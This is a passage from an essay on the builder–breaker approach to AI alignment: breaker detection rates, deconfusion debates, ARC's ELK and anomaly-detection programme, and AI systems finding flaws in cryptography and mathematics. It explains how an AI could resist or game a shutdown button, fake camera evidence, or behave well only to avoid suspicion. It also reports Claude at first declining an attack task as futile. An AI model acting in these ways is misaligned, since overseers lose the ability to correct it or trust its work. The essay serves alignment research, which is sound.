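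Turner's experiment would measure how often training produces a bad motive, which is the right question to ask about training, but it is less clear whether the results would carry over to later models. Christiano observes that if the models of 2021 can do a task, later models probably can too. Current experiments can therefore more easily support a proposal that relies on models being able to do something than one that relies on models *not* learning something. Turner's conjecture relies partly on models not learning something, so Demski's caution seems reasonable. But it is a reason to repeat the experiment on larger models, not to discard the method untested.

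### What survival is worth

Christiano never expected a proof of safety. He thought researchers would at best have some convincing arguments and some years of trying and failing to think of a plausible way for the scheme to go wrong. They could then try to explain why no such failure seemed possible. He also thought experiments would probably reveal places where the theory didn't quite match reality, and researchers would have to check whether those mismatches could allow a failure.

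Years of failed attempts to break a proposal are good evidence that it is sound only if those attempts would probably have succeeded on a flawed one. For example, suppose that 200 out of 1,000 proposals are sound, meaning that they would work if developers used them, and that the breaker never rejects a sound one. If the breaker catches 90% of the 800 flawed proposals, 80 of them survive along with the 200 sound ones. A surviving proposal then has a 71% chance of being sound (200 in 280).

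| Flawed proposals the breaker catches | Flawed survivors, out of 800 | Chance that a survivor is sound, starting from 20% | Chance that a survivor is sound, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 33% | 10% |
| 90% | 80 | 71% | 34% |
| 99% | 8 | 96% | 84% |

The conclusion also depends heavily on the starting figure. For eliciting latent knowledge, 20% is generous, since nobody found a solution among the 197 contest entries. If only 5% of proposals are sound, one that survives a breaker with a 90% detection rate is still more likely to be flawed than sound.

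Breakers may also reject sound proposals. Under the worst-case standard, a proposal that fails in any possible world counts as flawed, so this happens only when the breaker's story seems possible but isn't. But many developers will consider a proposal sound if it works in the actual world, and breakers will reject more proposals that are sound by that standard. Suppose a breaker catches 90% of flawed proposals and also rejects half of the sound ones. A survivor now has only a 56% chance of being sound, and a rejected proposal has a 12% chance, not very far below the original 20%.

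A breaker who rejects 90% of the flawed proposals and 90% of the sound ones provides no information, because a proposal has a 20% chance of being sound whether it survives or is rejected. Breakers would be just as uninformative if they accepted Shah's all-purpose objection, that training might teach a system something bad in a circumstance nobody considered.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches the same conclusion about tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. How much a clean result shows depends on how differently the test turns out for safe and unsafe models. Suppose a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, because 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones would have resisted. If the campaign instead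 succeeded against 85% of safe models, a failure would cut the odds by only a third.

On a fixed list of prompts, an unsafe model might misbehave on one prompt in 1,000 and a safe model on one in 2,000. Kaur calculates that developers would then need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get as much evidence as the single well-aimed campaign gives. If they saw no failures on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark, an initial 50% suspicion that the model is unsafe would fall only to about 43%.

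These rates are made up, but cryptography has a real record of proposals that survived an initial search. In 2017, the US standards agency NIST published 69 candidate designs for encryption and digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted how many had been broken by November 2023. A design counted as broken if someone had publicly shown that its weakest proposed version was easier to crack than AES-128, a standard cipher.

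Cryptographers broke 21 of the designs in the first round of public review, which lasted about a year, and later broke 12 of the remaining 48. Reviewers in the first round thus found 64% of the 33 designs now known to be flawed. Bernstein warns that more may be flawed, which would make the share lower. Cryptographers broke one of the 12, SIKE, in 2022, a few weeks after NIST had advanced it to a fourth round.

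Before the first round, a design had a 52% chance of remaining unbroken in 2023. If it survived that round, the chance was 75%. But those reviewers had precise targets and could often demonstrate their attacks by running them. Alignment breakers have neither advantage when they argue about future AI systems. Nobody knows their detection rate, so we can't tell which row of the table applies to them.

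### Why a second search may add little

If two breakers each miss one flawed proposal in ten, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same flawed proposal only one time in 100. Adding the second breaker then raises the detection rate from 90% to 99%, and a survivor's chance of being sound from 71% to 96%. The improvement is smaller if the breakers tend to miss the same flaws, as two people who learned the subject from the same essays probably do.

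Suppose 20% of proposals are sound, and 5% of the flawed ones have a flaw that nobody with a certain training would think of. However many people with that training search, a proposal that survives has at most about an 83% chance of being sound. Adding one outsider who catches half of the flaws the group can't see raises that limit to about 91%. A mediocre breaker who thinks differently can therefore help more than any number of additional good breakers who think like the group.

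Bernstein's data contain a similar case. Four of the first-round survivors belonged to one family of mathematically related designs, and all four were broken at the same time. Counting their survival as four separate successes would have overstated the evidence. NIST chose 28 of the original designs for its second round, and cryptographers later broke ten of them (36%), compared with 25% of all first-round survivors. Random picks would rarely have done so badly, but because related designs fail together, we can't safely conclude that the experts' judgement was worse than chance.

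Software engineers face the same problem when a program passes a long series of tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* describes how a perfect record may do little to increase confidence if the tests could all succeed or fail together, for example because the procedure that checks the results may be unable to recognise a failure. An engineer needs additional evidence to rule this out. A few failures can even help, because mixed results show that the tests did not all have to give the same result.

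By the reasoning in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), occasional disagreement within a group of breakers is a good sign. If one member sometimes finds a flaw the others missed, their searches are at least partly independent. If they always find the same flaws, their agreement that a proposal survives adds little to one person's opinion.

Researchers could also estimate a group's detection rate by giving it proposals with known flaws and counting how many it catches, as they have begun to do with AI systems on tasks that have checkable answers. But the known flaws would have to resemble the unknown ones, and people can't plant the kinds of flaws they all overlook.

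For a similar reason, Barrett and colleagues recommend having people from outside the company challenge its safety case with the explicit goal of finding mistakes. They think developers will inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. Outsiders who have read the same literature may still share some of the developers' assumptions.

### Who has a reason to look for flaws?

A detection rate also depends on how hard people look for flaws. In an online discussion of alignment tournaments, one participant argued that the rewards favour builders. Someone who solved alignment would become famous, so builders have a motive to overlook weak points in their own ideas. Someone who refutes other people's proposals mostly annoys them, and doesn't show much talent if everyone believes that most proposals are easy to break.

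He had offered $1,000 on his profile page to anyone who changed his mind, and nobody had taken it up. He also recalled a community organiser writing of a "desperate need for critical feedback". Critics often said a proposal wouldn't work but didn't describe a failure in detail, so the builder had nothing to fix. This is one person's experience, and another participant replied that they had never noticed the offer.

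A participant with a background in computer security was less pessimistic. Yudkowsky earned much of his reputation by breaking other people's ideas, and security researchers have made this kind of work respectable through public rankings and bug bounties, which are payments for finding flaws. An alignment proposal could have a bounty that rises until somebody claims it. The other participant suggested also publishing how long each proposal had gone unbroken.

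ARC's contest paid builders, which made sense when ARC needed new ideas and could break most of them itself. A bounty for breakers would be more useful for a proposal that ARC can't break, because it might attract people who think differently from ARC's staff.

How much an unclaimed bounty reveals about a proposal depends on how well people have searched for counterexamples. The security specialist warned that breakers might run out of ideas and wrongly conclude that the builders had won. If nobody competent looks at a proposal, the detection rate is close to zero, and a proposal with a 20% chance of being sound still has about a 20% chance after a year on the list.

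## Whether the concepts must be clear first

To tell a real ELK counterexample from a mistaken one, the players have to judge whether a model knew that its answer was wrong, and they have no definition of knowledge. Some researchers think the field has to clear up concepts like this before it can trust its own arguments. If we apply their reasoning to the builder–breaker game, we get this argument:

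1. To decide whether a scenario is a counterexample, the players have to judge whether the AI in it knows something, deceives someone or has a particular goal.
2. The concepts of knowing, deceiving and having goals are confused.
3. Judgements that rest on confused concepts are unreliable.
4. Researchers should therefore clear up these concepts before they rely on the game.

### The case for deconfusion

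The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped to found, has long worked to clarify concepts. Nate Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that people have achieved "deconfusion" about a topic when they can think about it "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

His example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused too. By twenty, Soares was no longer confused. He was a worse mathematician than they were, but he could learn the coherent concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out in the meantime. Soares thinks a field can grow quickly once people can pass its concepts on accurately. Michael Faraday needed hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams to convey his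 intuitions about electromagnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in three lines.

Soares suspected that "optimisation", and the idea of "aiming" an AI at a task, were still too confused to use precisely. He admitted that if pressed to explain them, he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense. One of his puzzles starts with AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. Nobody needs to worry that AlphaGo will take over the world, however much computing power it has, because it reasons only about a Go board. Some alignment problems seem to arise only when an AI reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. It can't require accurate physics, because ancient people reasoned about the world without it. Perhaps the system must contain a small model of reality. But then someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one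 and a chessboard doesn't.

Breakers face this puzzle when they claim that a system would seize control of its own reward signal, because they assume that the system reasons about the world in which the signal exists.

Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) adds the worry that vague concepts can work well until something optimises for them. In his story, a Soviet factory rewarded for the number of nails it produced made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When the planners rewarded weight instead, it made nails like lumps of steel. This illustrates Goodhart's law, that a stand-in for what people want stops being a good one once someone optimises for it. Wentworth wants "True Names", his term for mathematical formulations of concepts that still work under heavy optimisation.

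In his example of a True Name, engineers build a secure device that leaks a radio signal, but make sure the leak has zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary still extracts information by analysing the leak in a more complicated way. The adversary could not have done this if the engineers had ensured zero *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

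A small example shows the difference. Suppose the secret signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak is its square. The correlation between them is zero, because the cases where the secret is −1 cancel those where it is 1. But an eavesdropper who sees a 0 knows the secret is 0, and one who sees a 1 can rule 0 out. The mutual information is about 0.92 bits, of the 1.58 needed to identify the secret completely.

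### Does the breaker need these concepts?

The breaker can describe much of the vault story without the disputed words. For example, Christiano and colleagues could write a human simulator as pseudocode, and the owners lose the diamond whether or not anyone calls this deception.

The players need the concepts to decide whether the proposal was supposed to prevent a given failure. In ELK, they have to judge whether the predictor knew that the reporter's answer was wrong. Under Christiano's worst-case standard, they have to tell strategic deception from an ordinary mistake.

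A breaker could avoid these judgements by using a standard that mentions only outcomes, such as "the diamond is never stolen", but no training strategy can meet that standard in every possible world, because some thieves could defeat any guard. The vaguer concepts are meant to separate failures that developers could hope to rule out from those they can't, so the first premise of the argument is hard to avoid.

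### Judging clear cases without a definition

The weakest premise is that judgements based on confused concepts are unreliable. People often classify particular cases correctly using concepts they cannot define.

The standard example in philosophy is the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier attacked it in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but it isn't knowledge.

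Most philosophers accepted this verdict, although they had no correct definition of knowledge to replace the old one. They could see the definition was wrong because they trusted their judgement about Smith more than the definition. If people could judge cases reliably only after defining the concept, nobody could have tested the definition against Smith's case.

Peter Geach made the general point in a 1966 commentary on Plato's *Euthyphro*. In that dialogue, Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father over a labourer's death and is sure that this is pious. Socrates asks him what piety is and refuses to accept examples as an answer. Geach objected to two assumptions he found in Socrates' questioning. One is that people who know that a word applies to something must be able to give a general criterion for applying it. The other is that examples are no use for finding out what a word means. Geach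 thought people know many things without being able to define the terms they use to express them, and that a set of examples may explain a word better than a definition does. Scholars still argue about whether Plato's Socrates held these views, but this doesn't affect Geach's criticism of them.

Some evidence seemed to count against relying on shared judgements, but later researchers failed to reproduce it. In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) gave American students a case like Gettier's. Most students from a Western background said that the person in it didn't really know, while most from an East Asian background said that he did. Machery and colleagues (2017), in *Gettier Across Cultures*, found that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States mostly agreed that such a person lacks knowledge.

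Christiano and colleagues also rely on clear cases. When a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, people don't need a theory of knowledge to agree that the predictor knew about it, just as Gettier's readers didn't need one to agree about Smith.

### When the dispute is about an unclear case

Someone who shares Soares's worries could reply that the difficult disputes in alignment aren't about clear cases. Philosophers have trouble with unclear cases too. In an example that Alvin Goldman discussed in 1976, a man drives through a district where people have put up dozens of fake barn fronts. He happens to look at the only real barn and thinks, "That's a barn." Philosophers disagree about whether he knows that it's a barn. If a definition of knowledge implies that he does, some will count the case against the definition and others in its favour.

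In ARC's last ELK counterexample, the predictor can't distinguish real smiling people from a faked picture of them. The players can agree about every detail of the predictor and still disagree about whether this is an ELK failure, so describing the case more fully won't help. To settle the disagreement, they have to decide what they wanted ELK to achieve.

One clear failure is enough to reject a strategy, but a strategy that handles every clear case may still fail in unclear ones. None of the strategies that Christiano and colleagues considered handled every clear case. If one did, developers would want to use it, so confused concepts would do the most damage then.

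Wentworth's nail factory example suggests that the builder needs clearer concepts than the breaker. If developers train an AI to give answers that people judge to be honest, a more powerful search is likely to find more dishonest answers that people mistake for honest ones. People's concept of honesty might be clear enough for them to recognise that a breaker's story describes a failure, but still far too vague to use as a training target.

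Wentworth acknowledges that people sometimes succeed without a True Name. Competitive markets and reputations gave people good nails long before economists had robust mathematical theories of either. The one-time pad is a cipher that combines a message with a random secret key of the same length and never reuses the key, and people could see that it was secure long before anyone could prove it. But he argues that people also got markets and encryption wrong by accident, repeatedly and sometimes disastrously. If they got alignment wrong, he says, the system would probably look fine at first, and without the right formulation they might not find out until it was too late.

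That is a good reason to want clear concepts before deploying a powerful system, but a weaker reason to want them before playing the game. If the players misjudge a case on paper, they reject a good idea or keep a bad one, and someone can correct the mistake later.

### Can the game clear up the concepts?

The argument also assumes that clarity has to come from outside the game. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski suggests that it can come from playing. In the early game, the plans and objections are very informal. If the breaker can't defeat an informal plan, the builder has to spell it out, and the late game is very formal. Along the way, players notice that terms such as "optimisation", "agent", "values" and "beliefs" keep coming up, and that confusion about them is holding everyone back. Once you have a vague but plausible plan in plain English, Demski recommends asking which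 terms you would have to define before you could fill in the details or judge the plan properly.

He thinks this helps unite two approaches, though he warns against applying the description too closely to the actual people. Researchers in Christiano's style iterate on partial solutions and expect the problem to become clearer as they go, while those in MIRI's style try to state the problem clearly from the start. Soares and Demski agree that stating the problem clearly is about half the work.

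Demski is less convinced by True Names. He doesn't think Wentworth is exactly wrong, but says the idea "sounds like magic". His counterexample is the quantilizer, an AI that picks at random from the best 1% of a person's likely actions. Its safety guarantee weakens if developers make it optimise harder, for example by choosing from the best 0.001%, so it doesn't qualify as a True Name. But the theory specifies how much optimisation is too much, and Demski thinks this is the right approach. He would settle for descriptions that are robust enough for the plan that uses them.

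#### Secret messages

Christiano cites cryptography as a precedent for getting clarity from informal stories. He says early cryptographers worked by telling a story about how somebody could learn something about your secret. Definitions such as "semantic security" developed from these stories only gradually.

For example, in public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message to you, but only you can decrypt it. You might call a cipher secure if an eavesdropper can't recover the message from the encrypted text. But suppose she already knows that the message is either "buy" or "sell". If the cipher always encrypts the same message in the same way, she can find out which it is by encrypting both words herself and comparing the results, even though the cipher meets your definition.

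In the early 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed semantic security, which roughly means that an eavesdropper with realistic computing power should learn nothing useful about a message from the encrypted text, apart from its length. This forces the cipher to use randomness, so that encrypting "buy" twice gives different results. Cryptographers later described attackers who could trick the recipient into decrypting other messages, and wrote stronger definitions to cover them.

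Christiano admits that most of theoretical computer science leaves this informal stage quickly. He thinks this is partly because its researchers prefer problems that are easy to formalise. He also argues that so few people have worked on alignment in his way that it isn't clear whether alignment research has stayed at this stage unusually long.

#### Polyhedra

Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, first published in 1963 and 1964, gives a more detailed account of how counterexamples can change a concept. It is a dialogue in which a teacher and students discuss Leonhard Euler's formula V − E + F = 2, which is meant to hold for the numbers of vertices (V), edges (E) and faces (F) of any solid with flat faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

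The teacher offers a proof, which works like this for the cube:

1. Remove one face and stretch the rest out flat. The total is now 8 − 12 + 5 = 1, so the proof has to show that this flat network always gives 1.
2. Draw a diagonal across each of the five remaining faces. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same: 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or one vertex, two edges and one face. Neither changes the total.
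4. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Adding back the face from step 1 makes 2.

A student then produces a picture frame. If its four sides meet in diagonal joints, it has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The class can deny that a picture frame is a polyhedron, but this looks like an excuse unless they can say what a polyhedron is. A better response is to find the step of the proof that fails. When you remove a face from the frame, you can't stretch the rest out flat, because the frame has a hole through it. So the proof had a hidden condition, and Euler's formula holds for solids that meet it. The class now has a more precise concept, which they might never have thought of without the frame.

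The concept of a face is also unclear. If we ignore the diagonal joints, the front of the frame is a single ring-shaped face, and so is the back. The frame then has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, so it satisfies the formula after all, but only because we have allowed a face to have a hole in it.

These examples show that a field can start with confused concepts and improve them by arguing about counterexamples, but not that this always happens. Anyone can check that 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 or whether the two encrypted texts match, but breakers of alignment proposals have nothing similar to check. Philosophers debating knowledge don't either, and more than sixty years after Gettier, their counterexamples haven't led to an agreed definition. One early repair required that the belief not rest on any false assumption. This deals with Smith, who falsely assumed that Jones would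 get the job. But the man looking at the barn doesn't seem to reason from anything false, so anyone who thinks he lacks knowledge needs another repair.

### What a formal definition gives the players

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues tried to formalise one of the concepts that alignment researchers use. An AI is corrigible if it cooperates when its developers try to correct it or switch it off. The paper concentrates on a simplified case with a shutdown button, and writes down what the AI's goal should achieve:

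- The AI shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get it pressed.
- Any new AI systems it builds also obey the button.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Suppose an AI runs a factory. The simplest design scores it on running the factory well, then switches to scoring it on shutting down if someone presses a button. If the AI expects 100 points from running the factory and 10 from shutting down, it gains 90 points by stopping people from pressing the button. If the numbers are reversed, it gains 90 points by pressing the button itself. The failure follows from the arithmetic, so nobody has to ask whether the AI "wants to survive".

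The obvious repair is to add a bonus after a press, so that the AI does equally well on average whether or not someone presses the button. Here the bonus would be 90. But the AI can exploit the bonus if it is calculated the wrong way. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and the factory earns 100 points in a good year and nothing in a bad one, for an average of 50. The designers set the bonus so that a year with a press is worth the average of the years without one. The AI can then arrange for someone to press the button in every bad year. The years without a press are now all good, so their average is 100, and the bonus brings the other years up to 100. The AI has doubled its average score by getting itself shut down half the time, which breaks the third condition.

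A better version calculates the bonus from how the year would have gone if something had prevented the press. The AI can no longer raise its average by choosing when the press happens. It acts as if nobody will ever press the button, so it doesn't interfere with the button. But it has no reason to repair a broken button, or to make the new systems it builds obey the button. The paper leaves open the problem of satisfying all the conditions.

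Formal conditions let the players derive these failures instead of arguing about them, but they can still leave out something that people meant. Soares and colleagues also say, informally, that a corrigible AI must not deceive its programmers. The conditions above mention only the button and the AI's normal work. An AI could satisfy all of them and still lie about the factory's safety record to get more materials, as long as the lie had nothing to do with the button. We can tell that this AI isn't corrigible only because we still have the informal concept and can recognise a clear violation of it. Similarly, if the engineers in Wentworth's example ensure that the radio signal carries no information, their device might still give away its secrets through its power consumption.

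### ARC's search for a definition of "explanation"

After ELK, ARC tried to replace the question of what a model knows with one it could define mathematically. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) starts from the same diamond and cameras. The plan was to find an explanation of why the model forecasts a picture of a diamond across many cases where nobody tampers with anything. In a new case, developers would check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast. If it didn't, they would treat the case as suspicious, even if they didn't know what had happened.

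This requires a definition of an explanation. In 2023, Filan discussed the plan with Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC. ARC's paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* had posed the problem of making informal mathematical reasoning precise, and the hope was that a solution would define an anomaly mathematically.

The idea is to assume things are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If a number's chance of being prime didn't depend on whether the number two below it was prime, about one number in 191 (13.8²) would start a pair. Adding up the corresponding chance for every number below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

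There are actually 8,169. The estimate is too low because it ignores the fact that every prime above 2 is odd, so the number two places later is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. Correcting for this, and for similar connections involving division by 3, 5 and so on, raises the estimate to about 8,250. The same reasoning implies that there are infinitely many twin primes. It isn't a proof, but mathematicians generally find it convincing.

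ARC's no-coincidence principle is the conjecture that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation of this kind, and that in the right formal language the explanation isn't much longer than the statement of the fact. A neural network is a mathematical object, so facts about its behaviour should have such explanations too. ARC hoped to find them automatically while training the network. People wouldn't have to understand them, because other programs would use them to check the network's behaviour.

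### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plan. His *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) is the first in a series of posts explaining why. He gave the full plan roughly a 0% chance of working, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%. ARC supported his writing the posts and later linked to them on its site.

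He worried most about facts that a network has picked up from its training data. If you type "Barack" into a language model, it continues with "Obama". The full explanation involves American politics, and nobody can find that inside the network, so the method has to accept the pattern as a brute fact. But "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" is also a pattern in the data. If the method accepts that as a brute fact too, it will miss a model that behaves nicely only to avoid suspicion.

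Drawing the line seems to require knowing what the model understands. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be better by ordinary standards, but a method that rewarded such explanations might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never explain the model's deception. ARC's usual answer was that the explanation only has to contain as much knowledge as the model does. Matolcsi never understood how to make that precise, and he worried that it wouldn't make sense for a network that only does something simple, such as finding the second-largest number in a list.

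Explanations that mention goals cause a similar difficulty. We explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that competent staff have the job of putting it there. The corresponding explanation for the vault is that a competent AI has the goal of making the cameras show a diamond. This is true whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the picture, so it doesn't help us tell the two apart. But Matolcsi thinks that in a world full of people and AI systems, no concise explanation can avoid mentioning goals.

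Matolcsi also doubted that anyone could define "the usual reason". Suppose a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots to grab the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down. This has never happened before, but the AI has done its job. A method that flags every unusual explanation would treat this like a faked picture. Matolcsi expected false alarms even when a thief used an unfamiliar drill, while others at ARC thought only something more outlandish would cause them. He wasn't sure the disagreement was meaningful, since nobody had an algorithm to argue about.

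The conceptual questions from the deconfusion argument have therefore returned in a different form. ARC set out to avoid defining knowledge, but its researchers ended up asking what a model knows, which goals an explanation may mention, and when two things happen for the same reason. Matolcsi's experience is also relevant to Soares's point that clear concepts can pass from one person to another. He had volunteered to write up ARC's plans, but after more than a year there he still couldn't present them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. Part of the difficulty may have been his own, but Shah had the same trouble when he tried to reproduce Christiano's intuitions about failure stories.

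### The programme in 2026

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) announced the narrower goal of predicting neural networks' behaviour more accurately than one can by sampling, which means running them on random inputs. ARC believed this was generally possible, and called its "matching sampling principle" a "semi-formalization" of that belief. Under this principle, for any type of network, there should be a method that analyses the network directly and does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type.

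Michael Winer of ARC illustrates the difference by asking what share of the numbers below about a billion (2³⁰) have an even number of prime factors. If you check 1,000 of them at random and find 520, sampling gives an estimate of 52%, because it assumes that the rest resemble those you checked. ARC's kind of method starts from an argument that the share should be about half and that one number's result has no connection to another's. The 1,000 results are then no evidence about the rest, so the estimate rises only to about 50.000002%. ARC's researchers call such methods "mechanistic". They have no clear definition of the word, but one rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, an assumption that a deceptive AI would exploit.

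ARC now has a theorem of this kind. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of simple networks with random weights over random inputs. Their method calculates how each layer changes the distribution of the inputs, without running any inputs through the network. It keeps track of the units' averages, how the units vary together, and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve.

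For a network with *n* units in each layer, sampling needs computation proportional to *n*²/*ε*² to reach a typical error of *ε*. The new method needs computation proportional to *n*/*ε*², provided the error is small enough for the size of the network. In experiments on networks with 256 units per layer, it beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the estimated event became rarer. This is encouraging for estimating the probability of rare failures, like Christiano's example of an AI that turns murderous once in a quadrillion decisions.

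However, a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, including how to deceive. ARC also has to deal with trained networks, whose weights contain structure that a general method will miss. It plans to record this structure as it appears during training and supply it to the estimator as advice. Winer wrote that ARC didn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. He also thought the most neglected part of the programme was the question of what the AI should be aligned *to*.

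In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied to Matolcsi in the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. The researcher wrote that ARC had once expected to treat some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess, as brute facts, but now aimed to explain everything about a system that only computes. For example, the method should predict how much losing its queen reduces a chess model's chance of winning, more accurately than playing many games would. Brute facts would come only from data about the outside world, and the method would prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple because it takes up a tiny part of the model. "The model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method shouldn't accept it as a fact about the data.

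This is a clearer answer than Matolcsi had when he left, and it gives a principled reason to treat his two examples differently. But it is still only a plan. The same researcher wrote that dealing with real data wasn't ARC's main focus, and that ARC still had to work out how to choose which facts about the data to model. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

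In 2026 Christiano also returned to ARC as its executive director. His *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes the programme as two bets. One is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The other is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, which he considers less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

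ARC is also running a new public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, for better ways to predict the output of random networks. People can measure how far each estimate is from the right answer, whereas in the ELK contest ARC's researchers had to decide whether each counterexample was convincing. Christiano thinks the programme is now specific enough that, if it fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months. That would settle whether ARC can explain what networks compute, but ARC would still have to define what it means for a model to do well "for the wrong reasons".

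## AI systems as builder or breaker when a machine can check the result

Computers can check some counterexamples, as they can score the entries in ARC's new contest. In those cases, an AI system playing the breaker can test thousands of candidates without waiting for a person to check them.

### Breaking computer programs

In early 2025, AI models were much worse at finding faults in programs than at writing correct ones. Sinha and colleagues built a test using 324 faulty programs from online contests. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found a counterexample for 7–9% of them, depending on the method. Judging by its contest rating, it could solve about 49% of the same problems itself.

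The faults were subtle. At least half of the programs had passed 17 or more tests before failing, and Sinha and colleagues had left out programs that random inputs would break. Showing o3-mini a correct program for comparison raised its success rate only from 8.6% to 9.3%.

Access to a reliable checker could help more. In one version of the test, each model wrote a program to search for a counterexample, plus its own simple solution to compare answers with. About 35% of these searches ended with a false counterexample, usually because the model's own solution was wrong. When the search could use a solution known to be correct, DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 4% to 15%.

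Those models are now long out of date. By 2026, AI systems were finding flaws that human experts had looked for and missed.

### Breaking a signature scheme

In 2022, NIST asked for more quantum-resistant digital signature schemes, which let people check that a message came from its supposed sender. An international team that included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute CWI developed one candidate, HAWK, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Experts reviewed HAWK for two years, and it reached the third round.

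Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. Cryptographers had thought that recovering a key for a small version of HAWK would take about 2⁶⁴ steps. The new attack needs about 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security, but HAWK would then lose much of its appeal.

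The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. An Anthropic researcher who wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography gave occasional advice, mostly about managing the project. Several AI agents worked in parallel. One wrongly rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it, even though both ran on the same model.

Claude took 60 hours to find a flaw in HAWK that experts had missed in two years of review. We can't calculate a detection rate for AI breakers from this result, because Anthropic didn't report how many schemes Claude had examined without finding a flaw.

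Anthropic could check the HAWK attack by running it. In the same project, Claude looked for attacks on a weakened version of the AES cipher. At first it wouldn't try, and wrote that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. After some encouragement, it found an attack in about a week that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. This attack needs far too much data to carry out, so the researchers had to check the reasoning themselves, and two of them spent nearly a month on it before they were confident it was correct.

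### Disproving a conjecture

A computer can sometimes check the reasoning too. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an unnamed internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is about spaces that resemble a sphere. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere because two numbers, such as latitude and longitude, specify a position on it. The four-dimensional sphere is the corresponding surface in five-dimensional space, and a position on it takes four numbers.

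Two spaces are topologically the same if you can match their points one to one so that the matching is continuous in both directions. They are *smoothly* the same if you can find a matching that also has no sharp corners or infinitely steep places in either direction. For example, matching each number x on one line to x³ on another is continuous both ways, but it isn't smooth because the reverse matching, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero. The two lines are still smoothly the same, because you could match each x to itself instead.

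The conjecture was that any space that is topologically the same as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same. A counterexample is a space that is topologically but not smoothly the same as the sphere. To show that a space is not smoothly the same, mathematicians have to rule out every possible smooth matching between it and the sphere. They can do this by showing that the two differ in an invariant, a quantity that has to be equal for any two spaces that are smoothly the same.

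OpenAI released a proof that the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The checker accepted the proof with no gaps and only the standard axioms, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). Disproving the conjecture takes only one counterexample, and the Lean proof doesn't address the papers' other results, including that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

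The papers disprove the conjecture in two ways, only one of which has a Lean proof. Kim Morrison, who had helped develop the theory behind the other, joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that it might therefore be nonsense, and invited readers to have their own AI systems work on a Lean version.

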